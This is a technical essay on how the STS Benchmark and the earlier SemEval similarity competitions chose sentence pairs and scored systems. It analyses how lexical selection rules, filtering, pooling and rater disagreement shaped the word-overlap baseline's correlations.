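Methods can score about 80 on the STS Benchmark without composition, meaning without working out who did what to whom. Up to that score, most of the gain over plain averages can come from better word weights and better word similarities. Random vectors with SIF, which use only word identity and word weights, score 66.6. A plain average of word vectors trained on ParaNMT scores 79.2, and BIT's combination of word weights, a dictionary and summed embeddings scores 80.9. None of the three methods uses word order. Their scores are Pearson correlations, so they are not strictly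 comparable with Sentence-BERT's Spearman correlation of 77.0, but they are in the same range.

Experiments with SimCSE's training data support the same conclusion. Gao and colleagues trained the supervised version on different kinds of sentence pairs, treating the two sentences in each pair as a match. Each run used 134,000 pairs and no hard negatives. The scores are Spearman correlations on the STS Benchmark's development set, where the unsupervised version scored 82.5. The middle column gives the word overlap between the paired sentences, where they reported it.

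| Pairs that training treated as matching | Word overlap | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 39% | 84.1 |
| Neutral | | 82.6 |
| Similar questions from Quora | 60% | 81.8 |
| Two captions of the same photograph | | 81.5 |
| ParaNMT paraphrases | 55% | 79.7 |
| Contradiction | | 77.5 |

The version in the last row was trained to give a sentence and its contradiction nearly the same vector, the opposite of what STS requires, yet it still scored 77.5. A contradiction is usually about the same people and things as the original sentence, so an encoder that recognises a shared subject and little else can score fairly well.

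Entailment pairs worked best, and they had the least word overlap of the three kinds whose overlap the team measured. Pairs with few words in common force the network to learn that different words can express the same thing. ParaNMT may also have scored lower for other reasons, since its pairs come from machine translation.

Hard negatives are the part of SimCSE's training that most directly targets composition, because a contradiction often shares its subject with the original sentence but changes the claim. Adding them to the full set of entailment pairs raised the development score from 84.9 to 86.2. This 1.3-point gain is small next to the gap of about 20 points between unsupervised SimCSE and untuned BERT, averaged over seven datasets. The method of turning the network's output into a single vector mattered even less. Averaging the word vectors scored 86.1, and using BERT's special sentence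 token scored between 85.8 and 86.2.

Composition does matter for some pairs. Cer and colleagues describe an error they call semantic blending. The pair "There is a young girl" and "There is a young boy with the woman" has a gold score of 1.0, but five of the best English systems of 2017 scored it between 1.9 and 3.9. Adding "with the woman" moves the representation of "boy" closer to that of "girl". Four of the five systems also scored a girl swimming with goggles and a girl swimming without them as nearly equivalent. Such pairs were a minority, though, and after rescaling, about 80 percent of the top English systems' scores were within one point of the human rating.

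The rise from about 80 to the 2026 scores above 90 is harder to explain. No method in these comparisons that ignores word order scores much above 80 on the STS Benchmark, so context and composition probably account for part of the rise. Larger training sets, better knowledge of names and rare words, and test pairs that leaked into the training data could account for the rest. Repeating Arora and Liang's word-shuffling test on the STS Benchmark with a current encoder would show how many of the last ten points depend on word order.

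## How the test pairs were chosen

Most of the competition organisers' rules for choosing sentence pairs used the same kind of information as the two baselines. The organisers compared sentences by shared letters or words, and from 2016 also by averaged word vectors. Depending on its details, such a rule can raise or lower a baseline's score.

### Why the organisers could not use random pairs

Agirre and colleagues (2012) explained that if they had paired sentences at random, the vast majority of pairs would have been totally unrelated. Raters would have given almost every pair a 0. There are also too many possible pairs to rate them all. In *Crisscrossed Captions*, a collection of similarity ratings for captions and photographs, Parekh, Baldridge and colleagues (2020) calculated that 25,000 captions form about 312 million pairs.

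A simplified calculation shows what a random sample would do to a correlation. Suppose every pair is either related or unrelated, and that word overlap is on average $\delta$ standard deviations higher for related pairs. If a share $p$ of the pairs is related, the correlation between overlap and relatedness is

$$r = \frac{\delta\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2 p(1-p)}}$$

When $\delta = 3$, overlap separates related from unrelated pairs very well. The correlation is 0.83 if half of the pairs are related but 0.09 if one in a thousand is, although overlap works equally well in both cases. The correlation would fall in the same way for any method, so the organisers needed a sample with a reasonable balance of similar and dissimilar pairs, and an easy way to find the similar ones.

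They started from existing collections, such as news sentences that other researchers had labelled as paraphrases or non-paraphrases. They rejected pairs from a textual-entailment competition because one sentence was typically much shorter than the other. To choose among the remaining candidates, they mostly used *string similarity*, which compares two texts letter by letter and runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Unlike word overlap, it depends on the order of the letters, but sentences with many words in common usually score high on both.

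### The rules from 2012 to 2017

| Year | Kind of text | How the organisers picked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | News paraphrases | Equal numbers from five bands of string similarity between 0.4 and 0.8, separately for paraphrases and non-paraphrases |
| 2012 | Video captions | Four bands between 0.5 and 0.8, half from the same video and half from different videos |
| 2012 | Dictionary definitions | Word overlap, half from matching word senses and half from non-matching ones |
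| 2013–2016 | Headlines | High and low string similarity in equal measure, half from the same news story and half from different ones |
| 2013 | Dictionary definitions | String similarity from 0.4 to 0.9 |
| 2014 | Image captions, forum posts, news summaries | String similarity from 0.6 to 1 |
| 2014 | Dictionary definitions, tweets paired with headlines | String similarity from 0.5 to 1 |
| 2015 | Image captions | String similarity, half from the same image and half from different images |
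| 2015 | Student answers | String similarity from 0.6 to 1 |
| 2015 | Forum posts about beliefs | String similarity from 0.5 to 1 |
| 2016 | Plagiarised answers, post-edited translations, forum questions and answers | Weighted word overlap or summed GloVe vectors |
| 2017 | Image captions | Summed GloVe vectors |

The main exception was the machine-translation data in 2012 and 2013. Most of those pairs consist of a machine translation and a human translation of the same sentence, so they are similar without further selection.

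In 2016 Agirre and colleagues used two rules and took about equal numbers of candidates from each. The first was a word overlap that gives rare words more weight. If $P(w)$ is the probability of word $w$ in the source texts, the similarity of two sentences is

$$\text{sim}(s_1,s_2) = \frac{2\sum_{w \in s_1 \cap s_2} \log P(w)}{\sum_{w \in s_1} \log P(w) + \sum_{w \in s_2} \log P(w)}$$

If all words were equally probable, this formula would give the number of shared words divided by the average length of the two sentences. The word-overlap baseline divides by the geometric mean of the two lengths instead, so the two formulas would agree for sentences of equal length.

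The second rule was the averaged-embedding baseline itself, using GloVe vectors that the organisers had trained on about ten million words from that year's sources. In 2017 Cer and colleagues kept only this rule, with standard GloVe vectors, and used it to pair captions from a textual entailment collection. They made new pairs so that the collection's entailment labels would not reveal the similarity scores.

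The STS Benchmark inherits these rules. Of its 8,628 pairs, 7,749 (90 percent) come from datasets that the organisers sampled by string similarity. The same datasets supply 1,000 of the 1,379 test pairs, and the other 379 are forum answers from 2016 and captions from 2017. The test set therefore has no dataset of randomly paired sentences.

### How a rule moves the baseline's score

A correlation depends on how widely the scores are spread. Let $r$ be the correlation between word overlap and human ratings in some population of pairs. Now select pairs so that the standard deviation of overlap changes by a factor $u$. The new correlation is

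$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 + r^2(u^2-1)}}$$

A rating has a part that overlap predicts and a part that it doesn't. Selecting pairs on overlap multiplies the variance of the predicted part by $u^2$ and leaves the other part unchanged. If the correlation $r$ is 0.50, sampling that widens the spread of overlap by half ($u = 1.5$) raises it to 0.65, and sampling that narrows the spread to $u = 0.6$ lowers it to 0.33. Sampling evenly across the whole range of overlap therefore raises the baseline's correlation, and sampling from a narrow band lowers it.

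The formula assumes that ratings rise linearly with overlap, that they scatter equally around the line at every level of overlap, and that selection depends only on overlap. The competition data meet these conditions only roughly. Pairs were selected by string similarity rather than word overlap, so restricting string similarity to a band narrows the spread of overlap by less than the formula predicts.

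Whether a band is narrow also depends on what it is compared with. An even spread over the video captions' range of 0.5 to 0.8 has 0.3 times the standard deviation of an even spread from 0 to 1, which would reduce a correlation of 0.50 to 0.17. But random pairs are not evenly spread. If most of them have similar, low string similarity, the pairs in the band could vary as much as the random pairs, or more. The organisers did not publish the distribution for random pairs, so it is uncertain how large $u$ is, or even whether it is above 1.

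The sampling of video captions worked against the baseline more clearly. The organisers took equal numbers of pairs from the same video and from different videos, and drew both halves from the same bands of string similarity. Two captions of the same video usually mean similar things, and captions of different videos usually don't. But word overlap is little help in telling which half a pair belongs to, so it can only predict differences within each half.

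An invented example shows how much this matters. The two halves have mean ratings of 4 and 1, with a standard deviation of 1 inside each, so the standard deviation over all pairs is 1.80. If overlap has the same distribution in both halves and a correlation of 0.50 with the ratings inside each, its correlation over the whole dataset is 0.50 × 1/1.80 = 0.28. On the real video captions, the baseline's correlation was 0.30 and the best run's was 0.88.

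Setting a minimum similarity removes unrelated sentences with almost no words in common, which the baseline would have scored correctly. It also removes paraphrases in different words, which would have been the baseline's worst errors. One example is the bird pair from the rating scale, whose sentences share only "the", "is" and "in". Suppose "the" has its usual frequency, "is" and "in" each make up one word in 100, and every other word makes up one in 10,000. The weighted overlap of 2016 then gives the pair 0.25, compared with 0.43 for the baseline. Only the GloVe rule would be likely to select it.

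The GloVe rule can narrow the spread of averaged-embedding scores. This may be one reason plain averages did worse on the STS Benchmark's test set than on its development set. Pairs from the 2016 and 2017 competitions make up 27 percent of the test set and 8 percent of the development set. But word2vec's score dropped more than GloVe's, so selecting with GloVe did not penalise GloVe more than word2vec.

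### The 2015 filter

In 2015 Agirre and colleagues added a second stage of selection. They collected ratings for 8,500 English pairs, then used a program to select 3,000 of them. They wanted a more even distribution of ratings, high agreement between annotators, and pairs that were difficult for a string-matching baseline. They described these goals as partly conflicting.

The organisers also scored the systems on the full set of rated pairs, which shows what the filter did:

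| | All rated pairs | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 49.6 | 58.7 |
| Best run | 73.4 | 80.2 |
| Place of word overlap among the runs | 55th | 61st |

The baseline's score rose by nine points after filtering, although one goal of the filter was to make the test harder for string matching. The other two goals, an even distribution of ratings and high agreement between annotators, probably explain the rise. An even distribution widens the spread of ratings and high agreement removes noise, so both raise the correlation of any reasonable method. Agreement rose by 4 to 10 points on four of the five datasets. The full set also has a different mix of texts, but weighting the filtered scores by the sizes of the full datasets changes either score by less than two points.

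The filter's effect on string matching can be seen only by comparing the baseline with other systems. The baseline fell six places in the ranking, so the filter helped some competing runs more, but the gap between it and the best run narrowed from 23.8 to 21.4 points. The organisers defended the filter as a way to guarantee a minimum quality for new kinds of text, but thought it might be less necessary for headlines and captions, where their sampling had already worked.

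### Scores on single datasets

The yearly averages hide large differences between datasets. The table lists the baseline's scores next to the best score any run achieved on the same pairs.

| Year | Kind of text | Selection | Word overlap | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Video captions | Matched halves | 30.0 | 88 |
| 2012 | News paraphrases | Matched halves | 43.3 | 73 |
| 2014 | Headlines | Matched halves | 51.0 | 78.4 |
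| 2015 | Headlines | Matched halves | 53.1 | 84.2 |
| 2015 | Image captions | Matched halves | 60.4 | 87.1 |
| 2016 | Headlines | Matched halves | 54.1 | 82.7 |
| 2014 | Image captions | One range | 51.3 | 83.4 |
| 2014 | Dictionary definitions | One range | 40.6 | 87.5 |
| 2014 | Forum posts | One range | 35.3 | 53.1 |
| 2014 | News summaries | One range | 59.6 | 78.5 |
| 2014 | Tweets and headlines | One range | 65.4 | 79.2 |
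| 2015 | Forum posts about beliefs | One range | 65.2 | 77.2 |
| 2015 | Student answers | One range | 66.5 | 78.8 |
| 2016 | Post-edited translations | Overlap or GloVe | 82.6 | 86.7 |
| 2016 | Plagiarised answers | Overlap or GloVe | 69.6 | 84.1 |
| 2016 | Forum answers | Overlap or GloVe | 41.1 | 69.2 |
| 2016 | Forum questions | Overlap or GloVe | 3.8 | 74.7 |

"Matched halves" means that the organisers sampled two groups of pairs, such as captions of the same image and captions of different images, in the same way by string similarity. The baseline trails the best run by at least 26 points on all six datasets with matched halves, and by less than 20 on five of the seven with a single range of string similarity. This fits the argument that matching the halves hurts the baseline, but the two sets of datasets also contain different kinds of text. When image captions moved from a single range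 in 2014 to matched halves in 2015, the baseline's score rose by nine points, possibly because of the 2015 filter.

Dictionary definitions allow a closer comparison, because the organisers used the same two dictionaries from 2012 to 2014 but changed the rule for choosing pairs every year. The baseline scored 58.6 in 2012, 28.3 in 2013 and 40.6 in 2014. The best score rose from 73 in 2012 to at least 84.3 in 2013 and 87.5 in 2014, so the pairs did not become harder in general. In 2013 Agirre and colleagues required a string similarity of at least 0.4 for definitions of matching senses and at least 0.5 for non-matching ones. Many pairs with different meanings therefore looked at least as alike as pairs with the same meaning. In 2014 they drew all pairs from non-matching senses.

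The spread in ratings also affected scores on translation data. In 2013 nearly all translation pairs were rated above 2, and most were rated between 3.5 and 5; the baseline scored 28.6 on them. In 2016 the organisers took up to 42 pairs for each of the six rating levels, and the baseline scored 82.6 on post-edited translations, above the median run (81.3) and four points below the best.

The 2016 texts were also unusually well suited to word-overlap measures. Many of the pairs consist of a machine translation and a version corrected by a human translator, who was told to change as little as possible. Each replaced word lowers the overlap, so overlap roughly measures how much the translator had to correct.

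The 2015 student answers come from a tutoring program about basic electricity, which gives them a small, shared vocabulary. On these answers, word overlap beat TakeLab, the trained system that the organisers ran for comparison, 66.5 to 61.8. It also beat TakeLab on that year's posts about beliefs (65.2 to 61.7), and in 2014 on tweets (65.4 to 65.0) and forum posts (35.3 to 33.3). All four kinds of text were new to the competition, which may again have put a trained system at a disadvantage.

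On forum questions, by contrast, the baseline was almost useless. The organisers took this as a sign that surface overlap is a poor indicator of whether two questions are similar, but HHU's "Overlap" run, which also compares words, did far better on the same pairs. A more likely explanation is that questions share many uninformative words, such as "what", "how" and "is", whatever their topic. The organisers selected pairs with some similarity in vocabulary or word vectors, which left little useful variation in the baseline's unweighted word count.

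### Spanish pairs picked by hand

The 2014 and 2015 competitions included a Spanish task. A program compared sentences from Spanish news and Wikipedia and kept pairs with a lexical similarity above 0.35. From these, the organisers chose by hand the pairs they expected to be challenging. One pair from 2014 has two sentences about America, one describing it as the second largest continent and the other as the second largest land mass.

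In 2015 the organisers noted that many similarity methods had relied on lexical matching, so they picked pairs that shared some vocabulary but had completely different meanings. The best score on news fell from 84.5 in 2014 to 68.3, and the best on Wikipedia sentences fell from 78.0 to 70.6. Word overlap scored 50.6 over both datasets, higher than five of the 16 runs. The organisers did not report the baseline for the 2014 Spanish data, so it is unclear how much the new pairs lowered its score. The new pairs clearly made the task harder for the more elaborate systems, too.

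For one 2016 dataset, the organisers hand-picked pairs of Spanish and English sentences from news articles in both languages. They noted that STS datasets had typically been built using lexical features, and they expected hand-picking to put systems that relied on such features at a disadvantage. But the best run on this dataset, by the team UWB, scored 91.2 with an unsupervised word aligner that extended the method of Sultan and colleagues by giving rare words more weight.

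The choice of pairs may explain this result. The pairs ranged from exact translations, through paraphrases and sentences that shared vocabulary but had different topics, to unrelated sentences. Such a wide range makes a high correlation easier to reach, even if some of the pairs are misleading. Picking pairs by hand does not by itself make lexical methods fail, although later researchers built test sets on which they do.

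### An artefact of selection or a fact about language

The baselines may succeed because the organisers selected similar sentences by looking for shared words. Alternatively, sentences about the same thing may naturally share words, in which case any fair sample would show this.

The organisers' data do not support the simplest version of the first interpretation. Several of their rules, including the matched halves and the 2013 rule for definitions, made string similarity less informative. The average rating of the English pairs also fell from 3.5 in 2012 to 2.3 in 2017, which Cer and colleagues attribute to differences in selection and filtering. But the rules could also have removed many paraphrases with few words in common, and we can't tell how many from the selected pairs.

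A direct test would draw pairs from one pool of sentences with and without a lexical rule, have people rate both samples, and score the baseline on each. The sample drawn without the rule would need some other source of similar pairs, since almost all random pairs would be rated zero. None of the organisers' papers reports such a test, but two later datasets come close.

Abdalla and colleagues had people judge the relatedness of 5,500 English sentence pairs from seven sources. They chose the pairs from most sources with a lexical rule, for the same reason as the STS organisers, but for tweets they instead paired ones about the same target, such as Donald Trump or abortion. The table shows the Spearman correlations of word overlap and a trained Sentence-BERT model with human judgments on four of the sources.

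| Source | Word overlap | Sentence-BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Formal and informal versions of sentences | 69 | 86 |
| Pairs from the STS competitions | 60 | 79 |
| Book reviews | 44 | 73 |
| Tweets about the same target | 20 | 49 |

Word overlap did worst on the tweets, the only source whose pairs were not chosen by a lexical rule. The trained model also did worst there, so part of the drop comes from the tweets themselves or from the narrow choice of topics. But overlap dropped more than the model did, reaching 41 percent of the model's score on the tweets and 55 to 80 percent on the other six sources. This is moderate evidence that lexical selection raises the baseline's score.

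Over all sources, word overlap had a correlation of 57 with relatedness. The correlation was only 14 among pairs in the lower half of the relatedness scale, compared with 52 in the upper half. Abdalla and colleagues also found that many related pairs share few words, while pairs with high overlap and low relatedness are rare. This supports the second interpretation, since shared words seem to be good evidence of related meaning even though their absence proves little. However, the sampling contributed to the pattern, because when the team paired unrelated sentences from several of the sources, it accepted only pairs that shared 25 to 75 percent of their words. Unrelated pairs with very high overlap therefore had little chance of entering the data.

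Parekh and colleagues used photographs instead of a lexical rule to choose their caption pairs. For half of the pairs, they found two photographs that an image model rated as similar and took one caption from each. Each of the other pairs has two captions of the same photograph. Most pairs from similar photographs had ratings below 3, as did many pairs from the same photograph, since one person may describe the room and another the dog on the sofa.

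On a random sample of 1,000 of these pairs, averaged GloVe vectors had only a weak positive correlation with the ratings. Most of the cosines lay between 0.8 and 1.0. Even a pair that people rated 0.2, with one caption about a man with a frisbee and the other about swans in a pond, had a cosine of 0.84. This suggests that averages do less well when pairs aren't selected by their text, but it is not conclusive, because unweighted GloVe averages also did poorly on several STS datasets, and Parekh and colleagues did not also select pairs by text from the same captions for comparison.

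Both interpretations are therefore partly right. Shared words are real evidence of shared meaning, but the rules for choosing pairs determined how strong that evidence looked on each dataset. The effect of the rules is clearest on dictionary definitions, where the baseline's score fell by half and then partly recovered even though the kind of text stayed the same.

More recent datasets use trained encoders instead of word overlap to select pairs. *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* (2022) describes a dataset of scientific findings paired with news reports about them. The researchers scored candidate pairs with Sentence-BERT and took equal numbers from each 0.05-wide score band between 0.4 and 0.9. According to *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), a later account of the same data, the vast majority of candidates scored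 below 0.4 and were therefore excluded.

*Claim Matching Beyond English to Scale Global Fact-Checking* (2021) reports a similar approach for messages that may contain the same factual claim. The researchers avoided taking only the pairs with the highest cosines, because these were likely to match in trivial ways. They sampled mostly around a cosine of 0.825 and added 100 random pairs for each language except Tamil. The STS competitions lacked random pairs like these, which provide a check on the selection. Without such a check, a trained encoder's score depends on the chosen bands, just as the word-overlap baseline's did in 2012.

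## What a correlation with human ratings rewards

A system gets a high correlation with human ratings on an STS test mainly by separating very similar pairs from very different ones. Misordering pairs with close ratings lowers the correlation only slightly, so word overlap can order such pairs badly and still get a respectable score.

### Six difficult pairs

Cer and colleagues list six English pairs from 2017 that were difficult for leading systems. The table adds each pair's word-overlap score, computed after lowercasing the text and removing punctuation.

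| Gold | First sentence | Second sentence | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | There is a cook preparing food. | A cook is making food. | 4/√(6 × 5) = 0.73 |
| 4.0 | The man is in a deserted field. | The man is outside in the field. | 5/√(7 × 6) = 0.77 |
| 3.0 | A girl in water without goggles or a swimming cap. | A girl in water, with goggles and swimming cap. | 7/√(9 × 9) = 0.78 |
| 1.8 | A man is carrying a canoe with a dog. | A dog is carrying a man in a canoe. | 6/√(7 × 7) = 0.86 |
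| 1.0 | There is a young girl. | There is a young boy with the woman. | 4/√(5 × 8) = 0.63 |
| 0.2 | The kids are at the theater watching a movie. | it is picture day for the boys | 1/√(8 × 7) = 0.13 |

Overlap ranks the four pairs with the highest gold scores in reverse order, and its Pearson correlation with the ratings on those pairs is −0.95. Over all six pairs, however, its Pearson correlation is 0.63 and its Spearman correlation is 0.43.

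The theater pair has by far the lowest overlap and also the lowest rating, and it supplies 78 percent of the numerator in the Pearson formula. Without it, Pearson falls to 0.17 and Spearman to exactly 0. Reimers, Beyer and Gurevych (2016), in *Task-Oriented Intrinsic Evaluation of Semantic Textual Similarity*, illustrate the general problem with Anscombe's quartet, four sets of points that look very different on a graph but all have a Pearson correlation of 0.816. In one of them, a single outlier produces the whole correlation.

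The five systems whose scores Cer and colleagues print for these pairs depend on the theater pair too:

| System | Pearson, all six pairs | Pearson, without the theater pair |
|---|---|---|
| DT_Team | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Word overlap | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| FCICU | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| ECNU | 0.42 | −0.03 |
| BIT | 0.32 | −0.56 |
| ITNLP-AiKF | 0.24 | 0.06 |

Word overlap beats four of the five systems here, but the organisers chose these pairs because strong systems got them wrong, so the result does not make word overlap the better method. On the full English track of 250 pairs, the best runs of these five teams scored between 82 and 85. A system could therefore score that high and still make serious errors on pairs that differ in one detail or in who did what.

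### How far coarse sorting goes

A system can correlate highly with human ratings without being precise. Suppose a test has equal numbers of pairs at each of the six levels from 0 to 5. This is close to the truth for four datasets from 2014, whose ratings Agirre and colleagues describe as roughly uniform. A system that can only tell the upper half of the scale from the lower half, returning 1 for every pair rated 3, 4 or 5 and 0 for every other pair, would have a Pearson correlation of about 0.88 with the ratings.

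Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of sentence pairs rated 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a system gives a score of 0 to pairs rated 0 to 2 and a score of 1 to the rest. The covariance between its scores and the ratings is 0.75, and their standard deviations are 0.5 and 1.71, so the Pearson correlation is 0.75/(0.5 × 1.71) = 0.88. The Spearman correlation is the same. A system that sorts the pairs into three groups (0 and 1, 2 and 3, 4 and 5) reaches 0.96, although it gives equivalent sentences the same score as sentences that differ in some details.

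The calculation shows that distinctions between neighbouring levels are worth only a few points, and even less on the 2014 dictionary definitions, because the ratings there cluster between 0 and 0.4 and between 4.6 and 5. A score of 88 does not mean that a system is sorting pairs into two groups, since real systems make errors of every size.

One track of the 2017 competition tested almost nothing but fine distinctions. It paired English sentences with Spanish translations of varying quality, so the two sentences in each pair were at least on the same topic. Of the test pairs, 53 percent had a rating of 5, 12 percent a rating of 4 and 22 percent a rating of 3. ECNU, the overall winner, scored 33.6 on this track and 81.3 on Spanish-English caption pairs. BIT scored 11.1 and 78.3. The best score by any team was 34.1 on the translations and 83.0 on the captions.

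The narrow range of ratings explains part of the drop, as with the pair-selection rules of earlier years. The translation track also had longer sentences and one expert rater instead of five crowdworkers. Many systems machine-translated the Spanish back into English, which could hide the errors they had to detect. Cer and colleagues concluded that fine distinctions are difficult to make and important for some applications, and that tests of them may need a measure other than Pearson correlation.

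### Pooled and averaged scores

In 2012 Agirre and colleagues first joined all five datasets and computed a single correlation, which they called "ALL". The results did not match the scores on the individual datasets well, and participants proposed two alternatives. The organisers published all three:

- **ALL** is one Pearson correlation over the pooled pairs.
- **ALLnorm** also pools the pairs, but first rescales a system's scores on each dataset with the straight line that best fits the human ratings.
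- **Mean** is the average of the five separate correlations, weighted by the number of pairs.

The choice has a large effect on the word-overlap baseline:

| Measure | Word overlap | Best run | Gap | Place of word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALL | 31.1 | 82.4 | 51.3 | 87th |
| ALLnorm | 67.3 | 86.4 | 19.0 | 85th |
| Mean | 43.6 | 67.7 | 24.2 | 70th |

Pooling datasets penalises a system whose scores tend to be higher on some kinds of text than on others. Suppose a system returns 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for pairs rated 0, 1 and 2 in one dataset, and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for pairs rated 3, 4 and 5 in another. The correlation is 1 within each dataset but −0.63 over the pooled pairs. Pooling probably lowered word overlap's score in this way, since its pooled score of 31.1 is lower than its score on four of the five datasets.

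ALLnorm uses the test ratings to remove these differences in level. Agirre and colleagues found that random scores, whose correlation is close to 0 on every dataset, reach 58.9 after rescaling. The best-fitting line through random scores is nearly flat, so rescaling replaces each score with roughly the average rating of its dataset. The rescaled scores then correlate with the ratings across datasets because average ratings differ between them. For example, translations tend to have higher ratings than another kind of text.

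If $B$ is the share of the variation in ratings that lies between the dataset averages, and $\overline{r^2}$ is the average squared correlation within datasets (weighted by how much the ratings vary in each), the rescaled score is

$$r_{\text{norm}} = \sqrt{B + (1-B)\,\overline{r^2}}$$

For random scores the second term is about zero, so $B$ is 0.589² = 0.35. A crude system with a correlation of 0.40 within every dataset then gets 0.67, which is almost the same as the baseline's score. A good system with a correlation of 0.80 gets 0.87, so the rescaling halves the gap between the two systems from 0.40 to 0.20.

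Differences between datasets can also make a bad run look good on ALL, the pooled measure. The winning team's run with near-zero correlations on two of the five datasets came 8th on ALL but 71st on Mean, the average across datasets. Soft cardinality came 15th on ALL, 5th on ALLnorm and 3rd on Mean. The 2012 organisers acknowledged that their metric was not completely satisfactory, and in 2014 they ranked systems by the weighted average.

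Later papers still mix pooled ("all") and averaged ("mean") scores. *Sentence Meta-Embeddings for Unsupervised Semantic Textual Similarity* (2019) reports an unweighted average, which differs from the competitions' scoring but matches that of several recent baselines. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius found that SentEval, a widely used evaluation toolkit, offered only the weighted and unweighted averages, so they had to program the pooled version themselves. *ReverseEOL* (2026), a paper on embeddings from language models, does not use MTEB's STS evaluation because its implementation differs from the code that comparable methods use.

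Pooling tests whether scores mean the same thing on headlines and forum posts, which matters to someone searching a mixed collection of texts. An average shows whether a system can order pairs of one kind, without credit for recognising the kind of text. Results from the two conventions should not appear in the same table.

### The ceiling set by disagreement

In the 2015 data, after filtering, the correlation between each annotator and the average of the others ranges from 72.1 for forum posts about beliefs to 88.8 for image captions. The organisers again treated these figures as an upper bound for systems, but a system can exceed them because each gold score averages several ratings.

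The true ceiling can be calculated from the agreement figure. Let $\rho$ be the share of the variation in one rater's scores that reflects real differences between pairs, and let the rest be independent noise of equal size for all raters. With five raters, the agreement figure $c$ and the highest correlation $m$ that a perfect system could reach are

$$c = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)/4}}, \qquad m = \sqrt{\frac{\rho}{\rho + (1-\rho)/5}}$$

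An agreement of 72.1 gives $\rho = 0.60$ and a true ceiling of 94. The table shows the same calculation for other datasets, along with the competition scores.

| Year | Kind of text | Agreement | Calculated ceiling | Best run | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Forum posts | 58.6 | 90 | 53.1 | 35.3 |
| 2014 | Dictionary definitions | 67.2 | 93 | 87.5 | 40.6 |
| 2015 | Forum posts about beliefs | 72.1 | 94 | 77.2 | 65.2 |
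| 2015 | Student answers | 82.2 | 97 | 78.8 | 66.5 |
| 2015 | Headlines | 86.9 | 98 | 84.2 | 53.1 |
| 2015 | Image captions | 88.8 | 98 | 87.1 | 60.4 |

The best run on dictionary definitions exceeded the supposed upper bound by 20 points. *TextME* reports a Spearman correlation of 92.3 for Qwen3-Embed-4B on the 2015 data. This is higher than any of that year's agreement figures, although those are Pearson correlations for single datasets.

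Noise in the ratings narrows the gap between a good system and a crude one, because it multiplies both correlations by the same factor $m$. If two systems would score 95 and 65 against noise-free ratings, the 30-point gap shrinks to 29 on the 2015 captions and 27 on the 2014 forum posts. The effect is small because the organisers averaged several ratings per pair. With only one, the gap on the forum posts would be 20 points.

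Treating the agreement figure as the maximum makes word overlap look much closer to the ceiling than it is. On the posts about beliefs, word overlap reaches 90 percent of the agreement figure but only 69 percent of the calculated ceiling.

The calculation assumes that raters make independent errors. If the same shared words mislead several raters, averaging does not remove the error, and a word-overlap method scores higher for making the same one. Rater quality also matters. In 2014 the organisers ran the task on CrowdFlower, a crowdsourcing service, with the template that had worked the year before, and agreement fell to 22.8. With selected workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk it was 73.6. Even those workers were only roughly precise, with about 90 percent of each worker's answers on a set of control pairs falling within one point of the organisers' own.

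Averaging also hides how raters disagreed. *Collective Human Opinions in Semantic Textual Similarity* (2023) collected 15 new ratings for pairs from the STS Benchmark and lists the canoe pair among those with high disagreement. A gold score of 1.8 could mean that most raters chose about 2, or that some thought the sentences nearly equivalent and others thought them unrelated, and a correlation with the average does not distinguish these cases.

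### Does a high correlation predict usefulness?

In 2014 the organisers, Agirre and colleagues, called the evaluation of STS "still an open issue" but defended Pearson correlation, averaged across datasets, as the best combination in general. They cited an analysis by Agirre and Amigó, then still in preparation, and repeated their 2013 objection to Spearman. Agirre and Amigó had also found that some applications need other measures, but the organisers left application-specific evaluations to future work.

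Reimers and colleagues tested the choice two years later. They asked whether the systems that do best on STS data also do best when people use them for something. They took 14 similarity systems from one software framework, ranked them on the 2012 competition data by 16 measures, and compared each ranking with the systems' accuracy on three tasks:

1. **Text reuse.** Decide how heavily each of 95 short answers borrows from a Wikipedia article, in four categories. Accuracy ranged from 43 to 70 percent.
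2. **Related or not.** Decide whether two articles from the German newspaper *Die Zeit* are related, with the journalists' own links as the correct answer. Accuracy ranged from 48 to 77 percent.
3. **Finding a related article.** Pick the article most similar to a given one from a set. Accuracy ranged from 6 to 67 percent.

Some of the alternative measures concentrate on one end of the scale. *Normalised discounted cumulative gain* (nDCG), a standard measure for search engines, ranks the pairs by the system's scores and adds up their human ratings, with less weight for lower positions. If $m_i$ is the human rating of the pair in position $i$, the sum over the first $k$ positions is

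$$\text{DCG}_k = m_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{k} \frac{m_i}{\log_2 i}$$

and dividing by the highest possible sum gives nDCG. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, measures how well a system identifies pairs rated below 1.5 ("low") or above 3.5 ("high"). The table shows the Spearman correlation between the ranking of the 14 systems under each measure and their ranking on each task.

| Measure on the 2012 data | Text reuse | Related or not | Finding an article |
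|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | −0.33 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Spearman | −0.34 | 0.17 | −0.04 |
| nDCG, all pairs | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| nDCG, top 3, 5 and 10 pairs | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| F1, low similarity | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| F1, high similarity | −0.52 | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| F1, low and high combined | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.61 |

Neither correlation predicted which systems would work well on the three tasks. Results on one task predicted results on the others far better, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.91. The same system was best on all three tasks, but it did not come first under any of the 16 measures on the STS data.

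The study covers only 14 systems, though, so a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.54 to differ significantly from zero at the 5 percent level. Only some measures involving F1 do so. The Pearson results are therefore compatible with no relationship or a modest positive one. Reimers and colleagues also tried 16 measures, so some were likely to look good by chance. Detecting text reuse should depend on recognising highly similar texts, yet F1 for high similarity did worst on that task. The tasks, two of them in German, also compare longer texts than the short English ones in the STS data, which may have made every measure less predictive.

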